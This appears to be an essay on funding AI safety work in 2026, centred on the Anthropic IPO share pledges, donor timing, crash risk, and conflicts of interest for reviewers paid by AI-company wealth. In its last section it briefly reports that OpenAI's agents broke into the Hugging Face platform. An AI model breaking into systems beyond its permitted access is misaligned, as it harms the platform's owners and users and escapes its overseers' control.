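For the third reason, a gift can act as a kind of match. Suppose a group accepts one dollar from Good Ventures for every dollar it raises from others, and does 3 units of good with each. Good Ventures' marginal dollar does 1 unit elsewhere. An outside donor's dollar does 3 units directly and also lets Good Ventures move a dollar to the group, which adds 2 more. The gift therefore does 5 units of good, five times as much as Good Ventures' marginal dollar, compared with three times as much without the match.

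Coefficient Giving doesn't show how it arrived at its range, which it published while trying to attract donors. The estimate is also a multiple of the immediate value of Good Ventures' marginal dollar, which may be so low in a severe funding overhang that five times as much could still be small. And it describes opportunities that expert advisers have picked out for people giving at least $250,000 a year, which small donors can't assume they will find alone.

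The multiple should fall as other donors fill these gaps. In 2025, Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures across all causes, more than double the amount in the previous year. Even European groups that are short of European donors may not be able to use much more money, since Europeans with knowledge of AI are among the people employers find hardest to hire.

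### When political money does harm

In *The Flood* (July 2026), Anton Leicht argued that an extra dollar spent on politics could do more harm than good. He expected employees of AI companies to become very rich within months and to find only a handful of advocacy groups able to take their money, most of which used similar tactics. A lot of money reaching politicians through so few groups attracts suspicion and provokes opponents to spend more. Leicht says that heavy spending by the AI industry had already made some candidates avoid the subject.

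Leicht's main example is a bill that two members of Congress, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, had published as a draft the month before. It would have turned the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI into national law, but would also have overridden many other state laws. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and one, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht worries that other politicians who care about safety will now be afraid to suggest a compromise. He wants donors to fund new groups with different political views and tactics.

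Leicht liked the draft, but he concedes it probably wouldn't have passed anyway. The groups that opposed it may also be right that waiting will get them a better law. But his case for variety doesn't depend on who was right about this bill. If the main groups have misjudged it and nearly all the money goes to them, nobody else will be able to try something different.

Lobbying was short of money in 2025, but Leicht thinks it could have more than its few organisations can use within a year or so. A lobbying group needs experienced political staff and trusted contacts, and both take longer to acquire than a donation. Donors could try to avoid this problem by funding new organisations before the largest gifts arrive.

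### Higher pay and more training

Money can bring more people into the field, but it may also just move people between organisations already in it. AI safety nonprofits can't match the salaries at large technology companies, according to BlueDot, so higher pay might attract some engineers from outside the field. But Sharp wrote in *Building the Talent Market to Meet New Philanthropic Ambitions* (December 2026) that funders with new AI wealth were trying to hire skilled staff from nonprofits and offering far more than the nonprofits could pay. This gives the funders more grantmakers by taking staff from the organisations they want to fund.

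Training is more likely to add people. MATS's autumn 2026 programme lasts ten weeks and gives each fellow $5,000 a month for living expenses and $8,000 a month for computing, or about $30,000 in total (MATS, 2026). If only one fellow in ten becomes a safety researcher who wouldn't otherwise have been one, those payments come to $300,000 per additional researcher, a quarter of the $1.2 million per extra worker in the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.2. The full cost is higher because MATS also pays for housing, meals and staff, and the programme takes up mentors' time as well.

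But more junior researchers won't help much if nobody can supervise them. MATS has added a track for people who want to found organisations or build up the field, which fits the shortages better. The Generator Residency, a new programme, trains generalists such as programme managers and operations staff. Training programmes also compete for the same people they are meant to supply. MATS's *Recruiting Lead* (2026) is an advert for someone to recruit for more than 40 posts a year at MATS itself.

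### Paying for AI labour

If AI systems can do safety research, donors could buy that research directly. In Forethought's October 2026 podcast *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures*, Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss the case for philanthropists buying AI labour once an intelligence explosion has begun. They also suggest that wealthy donors consider delegating much of their giving.

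AI labour would make the supply of work more responsive to money. A donor could get twice as much AI labour by paying for twice as much computing, without having to persuade people to change careers. In the pay formula, the labour-supply elasticity would be very large.

AI labour can make up for a shortage of researchers only to the extent that it can do their whole job. Suppose a study takes 1,000 hours: 800 for writing code and running experiments, and 200 for choosing the question and judging the results. If AI takes over the 800 hours, the same researchers can finish five times as many studies. If they also have to spend 100 hours checking the AI's work on each study, they can finish only 3.3 times as many. Beyond that, more AI labour adds nothing until AI can also do some of the choosing, judging or checking.

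The MATS interviews suggest that this limit is real. Experienced engineers noticed when AI had written badly designed code and told it how to improve, while junior engineers often accepted the code and somebody had to rewrite it later. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, and to place more value on people with good judgement about what to study. So AI could worsen the shortage of senior people before easing it. But the interviews are a year old and AI has improved a great deal since, so it may be able to do most of the judging sooner than those employers thought.

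If researchers aren't sure that an AI system shares their aims, they have to check its conclusions about how to make AI safe, and that takes people who are already scarce. Political work depends on relationships with officials, who may not want to negotiate with a machine. And if AI labour becomes extremely useful, companies and governments will bid for the same computing power, so AI labour may not stay cheap.

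### Taking a job or earning to give

Someone who could either work in AI safety or donate from a well-paid job should consider whom the AI safety employer would hire instead. In a 2024 survey, which a commenter quoted under Ball's post, leaders of effective altruist organisations estimated how much more valuable their first-choice candidate was than their second. The median answer was $50,000 for junior staff and $225,000 for senior staff.

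If the first-choice candidate for a junior post turns it down and gives the employer $50,000, the employer should be about as well off as before. The donor may do better by giving to one of the opportunities that Coefficient Giving recommends. Assuming that the employer's dollars are worth as much as Good Ventures' marginal ones, the donation would have to be this large to make up for not taking the job:

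| Post | Given to the employer | Given to work twice as cost-effective | Given to work five times as cost-effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | $50,000 | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| Senior | $225,000 | $112,500 | $45,000 |

These numbers are very rough. Ball noted that only seven people answered the survey, and the average answers were about twice the medians. Jason thought employers overrated their first choices, partly because they had seen those people do the job and could only imagine the others doing it. The figures also assume that the second choice clears the hiring bar. If nobody else does, the post stays empty and the employer loses everything the first choice would have done.

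Even so, the difference between the rows is useful. Many people who could do well in a junior research post could be replaced by someone nearly as good, so they might do more good by donating a fairly modest amount to neglected work than by taking the job. Someone who can supervise researchers, run an organisation or draw on experience to explain AI to officials is usually hard to replace, and would have to earn a great deal to do as much good by donating. A junior post can also help someone develop these skills, a benefit the survey's figures may not capture.

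People can change their minds as conditions change. Jeff Kaufman worked at a large technology company until mid-2022 so he could donate as much as possible, then moved to a nonprofit. In a post that the EA Forum Podcast (2026) republished in May, he writes that his family now gives much less money than before, but a larger share of its income.

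## The money from AI company shares in 2026

Funding conditions changed again in November 2026, at least on paper. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November at $83 each, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders say they will give 80% of their shares to charity. An Associated Press report carried by KSL valued that pledge at $112 billion at the listing price, more than twice the total Benjamin Todd had counted for all of effective altruism in 2021. The founders haven't decided when to give the money or to whom, and much of it may go to causes other than longtermist work.

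### What Anthropic and its staff have promised

The founders hold about 1.69 billion shares between them, according to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*. Their pledge covers four-fifths of these, or 1.35 billion shares, so each dollar change in the share price changes its value by $1.35 billion. Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut* reports that the price reached $111.53 on the first day and had fallen to $79.42 by 24 November. The pledge was therefore worth $151 billion at the peak and $107 billion three trading days later, a difference nearly as large as Todd's whole 2021 total. In March, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer had estimated the same pledge at about $38 billion.

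A fall in the share price in the first week is weak evidence about its long-run value. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* notes that Facebook's shares dropped below their offer price on their second trading day in 2012, and Dustin Moskovitz's Facebook fortune later paid for most of the grants in AI safety. The pledge's lack of legal force may matter more. Anthropic's listing documents describe it as voluntary and revocable, so the founders can give less, or later, without breaking a contract.

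Employees have also pledged shares, and the company adds shares of its own to their gifts. It donates three shares for each one given by a longer-serving employee, and one for each one given by a newer employee. A gift of $1 million in shares from an early employee therefore sends $4 million to charity. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, a summary of reporting by TechCrunch, estimates that employees may have pledged about $23 billion, which the company would match with about $53 billion.

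Anthropic has also committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. TechCrunch's figures assume a share price of around $95. At the listing price, the four promises look like this:

| Promise | Shares | Value at $83 | What could reduce or delay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | 1.35 billion | $112 billion | The founders can change their minds and have set no dates |
| Employees' pledges | About 240 million | $20 billion | Many employees can't sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
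| Company's matching gifts | 550 million | $46 billion | Employees have to make their own gifts first |
| Public Benefit Fund | 850 million | $71 billion | Anthropic owns the fund and chooses how to spend it |

That comes to roughly $250 billion, or about a sixth of the company. Dagens PS's *Anthropic ger bort fem procent* gives a slightly higher share, about 20%. The table may count some shares twice, because the founders are also employees and the company may be matching some of their gifts.

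The Public Benefit Fund is the least likely of the four to pay for longtermist work. Its first commitment is $200 million to study how AI affects workers. It may also give to nonprofits or directly to communities that lose jobs to automation, but it can't pay for lobbying or political campaigns, according to The News' *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*. So it won't help the lobbying groups that were short of money in 2025.

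### How much donors could spend, and when

Most of this money can't reach a charity yet. Some employees could sell part of their holdings from the first day of trading, and employees will be able to sell more shares after the company's earnings announcements, but many have to wait until spring to sell most of theirs. A few people already have cash, because Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares in February, and founders Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold more than $280 million the day after the listing.

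The other large pool belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a big stake in OpenAI. In July, Alexander Berger, who heads Coefficient Giving, estimated that the two pools total perhaps $400 billion, about half of it connected with the OpenAI Foundation. He was speaking with Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, at an event recorded in *What should we do about all this AI money?* in Asterisk, a magazine that Coefficient Giving funds. OpenAI doesn't plan to list before 2027, so the foundation can't yet sell its shares on a public market. It has pledged to give away $1 billion across all its causes by the end of 2026.

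The best-known forecast of yearly giving is in *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026), by Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff assumed that donors would aim to spend 10% of $370 billion in philanthropic assets each year, or $37 billion. If both companies doubled in value and donors aimed for 15%, the figure would be around $100 billion. Berger thinks 10% isn't a crazy assumption, but stresses that nobody can be confident about either the value of the assets or the spending rate. Reich notes that in earlier waves of new wealth, even the rich gave away only about 1 to 1.5% a year. At 1.5%, yearly giving from the same $370 billion would be less than $6 billion.

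### AI safety's part of the total

Current giving to AI safety is much smaller than any of these sums, though it is growing very fast. These are rough estimates for the three funders expected to give the most in 2026:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | An estimate of the AI part of its giving |
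| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Its giving in the first half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | A guess, based on $130 million of announced grants and the $1 billion pledge |

Together they come to $460 million in 2025 and $1.6 billion in 2026. The 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving counts only published grants from two of its funds, one of which also covers other catastrophic risks. The $1 billion for 2026 is plausible. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that the organisation is on track to give away $2 billion across all causes, and it committed $352 million to AI safety work in August alone.

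The rows can overlap. Longview and Coefficient Giving both advise other donors, so both may count a gift that they worked on together. Some grantees also pass money on, so a total across every funder in the field would count that money twice. The OpenAI Foundation's figure covers what it calls AI resilience, which includes biosecurity, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people and the safety of AI models. Only part of that figure would count as AI safety under a narrow definition.

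TechCrunch's interviews suggest that organisations linked to effective altruism and AI safety research will receive substantial donations from Anthropic's founders and employees, but these donors can give to anything from malaria nets to museums. The next table leaves out the Public Benefit Fund and the OpenAI Foundation and covers the remaining $178 billion, valued at the listing price. The percentages are invented.

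| Part of the $178 billion given away each year | If a tenth of that goes to AI safety | If three-tenths does |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $0.3 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 5% | $0.9 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 10% | $1.8 billion | $5.3 billion |

The new donors might therefore add a fifth to what the three funders expect to give in 2026, or they might more than quadruple it, so a plan that works only at one end of this range is risky.

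### Giving before the new donors arrive

The pledges lower the overall value of money in December 2026 but not its immediate value, which still depends on who is available to do the work and what they are short of. The overall value falls because far more money will probably be available in 2029, when a saved dollar would be spent. In the earlier example, the donor saw a 40% chance that money would be scarce in three years, which made a saved dollar worth 0.36. If the Anthropic money cuts that chance to 10%, the saved dollar is worth only 0.12. Saving is still better than spending the dollar where it does 0.05 units of good, but a donor who can find a use worth 0.2 today would no longer gain by waiting.

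Jeff Kaufman, who runs a programme for detecting new pathogens at SecureBio, made a similar argument in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (jefftk, 2025) a year earlier, when Anthropic was reportedly considering a listing at a value of $300 billion. He imagined a charity that will get $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year. A donor has $200,000 and can give it all now or split it equally between the two years. Giving the second $100,000 now raises this year's budget from $1.1 million to $1.2 million, or by 9%, while giving it next year raises a budget of $10 million by 1%.

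Kaufman left it there, but one can go a step further by assuming that each doubling of the charity's yearly budget adds the same amount of good. The gain is then proportional to the logarithm of the increase:

giving now: ln(1.2/1.1) ≈ 0.087

giving next year: ln(10.1/10) ≈ 0.010

The $100,000 does nearly nine times as much good this year, and no ordinary investment return could make up the difference. Kaufman regretted not giving more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began funding it, and was considering giving some of his savings to avoid repeating the mistake.

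He named three things that could prove him wrong: Anthropic might fail, the listing might take a long time, or its employees might want to fund different work. The listing has now happened, about seven months before the date forecast on the prediction market he cited. The employees might still want to fund different work, which matters a lot for some groups. If they never give to a campaign to halt AI development, money will be as scarce for it next year as it is now, and its supporters have no special reason to give now rather than later.

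The argument also fails if the charity can't use the money yet. A 9% larger budget doesn't produce 9% more work when there is nobody to hire. Kaufman knew from his own programme that growth takes time, so he especially favoured gifts that prepare organisations to use larger sums later. Hiring a good operations manager in 2026 may be worth more than hiring three researchers in 2027 with nobody to manage them.

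Large funders can do the same thing as Kaufman, with far more money. Suppose they expect the new money and give the charity $5 million this year instead of $1 million. The second $100,000 is then an increase of only 2%, and giving it early is about twice as good as giving it later, rather than nearly nine times as good. Berger said in July that Coefficient Giving was trying to spend faster to bridge the period before the new money arrives. In areas it likes, much of the advantage of giving early has probably gone. The advantage should be largest for groups that Coefficient Giving won't fund but Anthropic's employees eventually will, if a donor can guess which those are.

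### A lower bar with more good done

A large influx of money lowers the funding bar, but it can still do a lot of good. Suppose, to take an invented example from global health, that saving a child's life costs $5,000 at the margin today and $15,000 after new donors arrive. The last dollar then does a third as much good as before, but only because donors have already paid for everything cheaper. If they spent an extra $1 billion in the process, at an average of $10,000 a life, they saved 100,000 more children.

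A donor who gives the last $15,000 still saves a child, which is an excellent use of the money by almost any standard, but it is harder to be as effective as the first donors.

This only partly applies to AI safety. In the example, the cost of the marginal life rises because donors work through a list of real opportunities, and each dollar buys nets or medicine. In AI safety, the bar could also fall because most of the extra money goes on higher pay for the same researchers, in which case the total good done hardly grows. The fall in the bar would look the same in both cases, so it would be more useful to know how many more people were doing good work and how many new projects existed.

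### If AI shares crash

Every promise in the first table is in shares of a single company, so they all lose value together. The Public Benefit Fund makes this worse because it may receive another 2% of Anthropic's shares each time the company's value rises by half. The next threshold is $124.50 a share, 50% above the listing price. At that price, the fund would hold about 1.19 billion shares worth $148 billion, more than double its $71 billion value at the listing price. The money would therefore grow fastest when donors were already richest.

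Austin Chen wrote his questions about a crash for a strategy meeting in October 2026 and published them a week after the listing. If Anthropic's shares fell by the 80% he asks about, they would cost $16.60 and the founders' pledge would be worth $22 billion. That is still more than ten times what the three funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026. The field could therefore still have plenty of money after a crash if the founders kept their promise and cared about safety as much as before. But employees with smaller fortunes might reasonably decide to keep more of their money, and older funders with money in AI would be cutting back at the same time.

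Safety work might be less urgent after a crash, but Chen gives a counterexample in which the government shuts Anthropic down in favour of a rival. AI would then be as dangerous as before, but much of the money for making it safer would be gone. I think this is the case worth preparing for, even if it is less likely than an ordinary slump.

Donors can protect themselves by selling some of their shares and buying something unrelated. This would help if only AI companies fell, but it would help less if a slowdown in AI brought down the whole economy, as some Anthropic employees told one of Chen's commenters it would. Donors should also avoid debt. Situational Awareness, a hedge fund run by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, had reportedly reached $45 billion before AI shares fell in July 2026. Its main holdings dropped by around 30%, and because it had invested borrowed money,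 it had to sell its whole portfolio of public shares, according to Newcomer's *The Abrupt Fall of Situational Awareness Is a Warning Sign*. A donor with the same holdings and no debt would have kept about 70% of the money and could have waited for a recovery. Employees who borrow against their shares to give sooner, as one essay suggests, would take on a milder version of the same risk.

### The comparison with FTX

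FTX's fortune rested on fraud, for which Sam Bankman-Fried is serving a 25-year sentence, whereas Anthropic has a real business. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, its shares cost about 40 times its sales over the previous year, which implies sales of around $37 billion. Investors may have paid too much, but a company can lose most of its market value and keep operating.

The gifts are also safer than FTX's, whose grantees had to worry after its bankruptcy that they would have to return money they had already spent. Kaufman told Transformer that donations from employees' legitimately earned shares wouldn't be reclaimed even if the whole AI industry collapsed. Anthropic's matching gifts differ slightly because they come from the company itself, but creditors generally can't recover honest gifts that a company made while solvent. A charity that sells donated shares promptly should be able to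 rely on the cash.

But money that a donor has only promised is about as risky as it was in 2022. Even without fraud, a grantee who has hired staff on the strength of a pledge can't pay them if the shares crash or the donor changes their mind. The field also again expects most of its growth to come from one young company with a volatile share price. The director of Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on animal welfare, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. That is harder at the moment because the alternatives to Anthropic's donors are much smaller or also own a lot of AI shares.

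### Careers and hiring

Some of the people who changed careers in 2021 and early 2022 needed their second grant just after FTX failed. A similar gap in funding could occur in 2027 even without a crash, because gifts may arrive later than expected. Once employees can sell their shares, they still have to choose charities, and the grantmakers who could advise them are already scarce. If an organisation with a yearly budget of $3 million expects gifts to double that budget next spring, and in January hires ten people at $300,000 a year each, it will need another $3 million from somewhere else for every year the gifts are late.

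Organisations can't just wait, though. If they all put off hiring until the money arrives, the new donors will find nobody able to use it, and the overhang will be worse than it had to be. The sensible preparations are those that would be useful even if the boom turns out to be small. For example, GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by phone, has raised investment to build up its supply of cheap handsets, since a shortage would have slowed it down. An AI safety group could similarly train managers, document its procedures and fix its accounts before it hires researchers.

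Someone thinking of leaving a good job would benefit from knowing how many months of salary the new employer already has the money to pay. Two years of secured pay is a reasonable basis for a move. An employer's expectation of Anthropic money gives a candidate very little assurance unless the donor and the amount are definite. The risk is smaller for a software engineer who could go back to industry than for someone giving up a tenured post.

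### Money that waits in donor-advised funds

Even money that donors have irrevocably given may not be spent for years. Reich calls donor-advised funds a scandal. The donor gets the full tax benefit at once, the law doesn't require the fund to pay out anything in a given year, and the company managing it earns fees for as long as the money stays there. He says wealth advisers are marketing these funds to newly rich Anthropic employees, who are mostly young, work full time, and will be tempted to put off deciding where the money should go.

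Berger is less worried because he believes donor-advised funds pay out around 20% of their assets a year on average, compared with about 5% for private foundations. Reich accepts that the industry reports 15 to 20%, but says it doesn't publish figures for each fund, so the average can hide funds that pay out nothing. For example, if one of two $100 million funds pays out 40% and the other pays out nothing, the average is still 20%.

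The harm from waiting depends on what the money could have done meanwhile. If it would only have raised the pay of researchers who already had jobs, leaving it in a fund for a year does very little harm. The fund also holds the employee to the gift, and it can sell the shares and buy something safer without the donor paying capital-gains tax. But a donor who expects transformative AI within a few years has little time to wait. Reich suggests using a fund only with a commitment to pay out 10 or 20% a year. Ignoring investment returns, a fund that paid out 20% of its remaining money each year would distribute about two-thirds of the total in five years, and one that paid out 10% would distribute about two-fifths.

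These funds also can pay for almost no lobbying, so an employee who puts everything in one for tax reasons has mostly given up the option to support it. Money outside them should therefore stay valuable for lobbying even if research has more money than it can use.

### Paid by the people they examine

In February 2026, Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the dangers of its own models. The policy recommends that large AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and it requires reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy and had earlier run Open Philanthropy's longtermist grantmaking, then pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing. Reviewers who own no Anthropic shares might therefore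 still depend on donations from people with large holdings.

Donations from AI company employees could influence the field without anyone making threats. A group that expects half its budget from Anthropic's staff may soften a report without being asked. Advisers may avoid recommending campaigns to stop AI development because they fear annoying clients who work at AI companies. Donors also tend to support people they agree with, so groups that want to regulate AI companies gently could grow tenfold while groups that want to halt them stay the same size. The balance of opinion in the field would then shift even if every employee gave sincerely and no grantee changed its mind. Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI US, has already accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests.

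Giving shares away doesn't fully remove the conflict of interest either. Anthropic's founders together control 50.1% of the votes through a special class of stock, and a founder can keep a say in those votes after giving away 98% of their ordinary shares. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who invested in Anthropic early, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally, but the nonprofit will still have more to give if Anthropic does well.

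One argument for taking the money is that refusing it may reduce scrutiny of AI companies rather than make that scrutiny more independent. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company brought in Redwood Research to help analyse the incident. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November. Berger told Smith that this kind of expertise clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy, and that government AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff. The Next Web, however, concluded from the same case that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on how highly investors value them.

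Some precautions would be easy to take. Groups could publish how much of their money comes from people who work at AI companies or hold large stakes in them, which one commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum called the bare minimum. Donors could pay for three years at once, so that they couldn't cut off a group after a report they disliked. Reviewers could refuse money from the staff of any company they are examining and ask donors without AI shares to make up the difference. There are few such donors, so their money is unusually valuable to groups that need it to stay independent.
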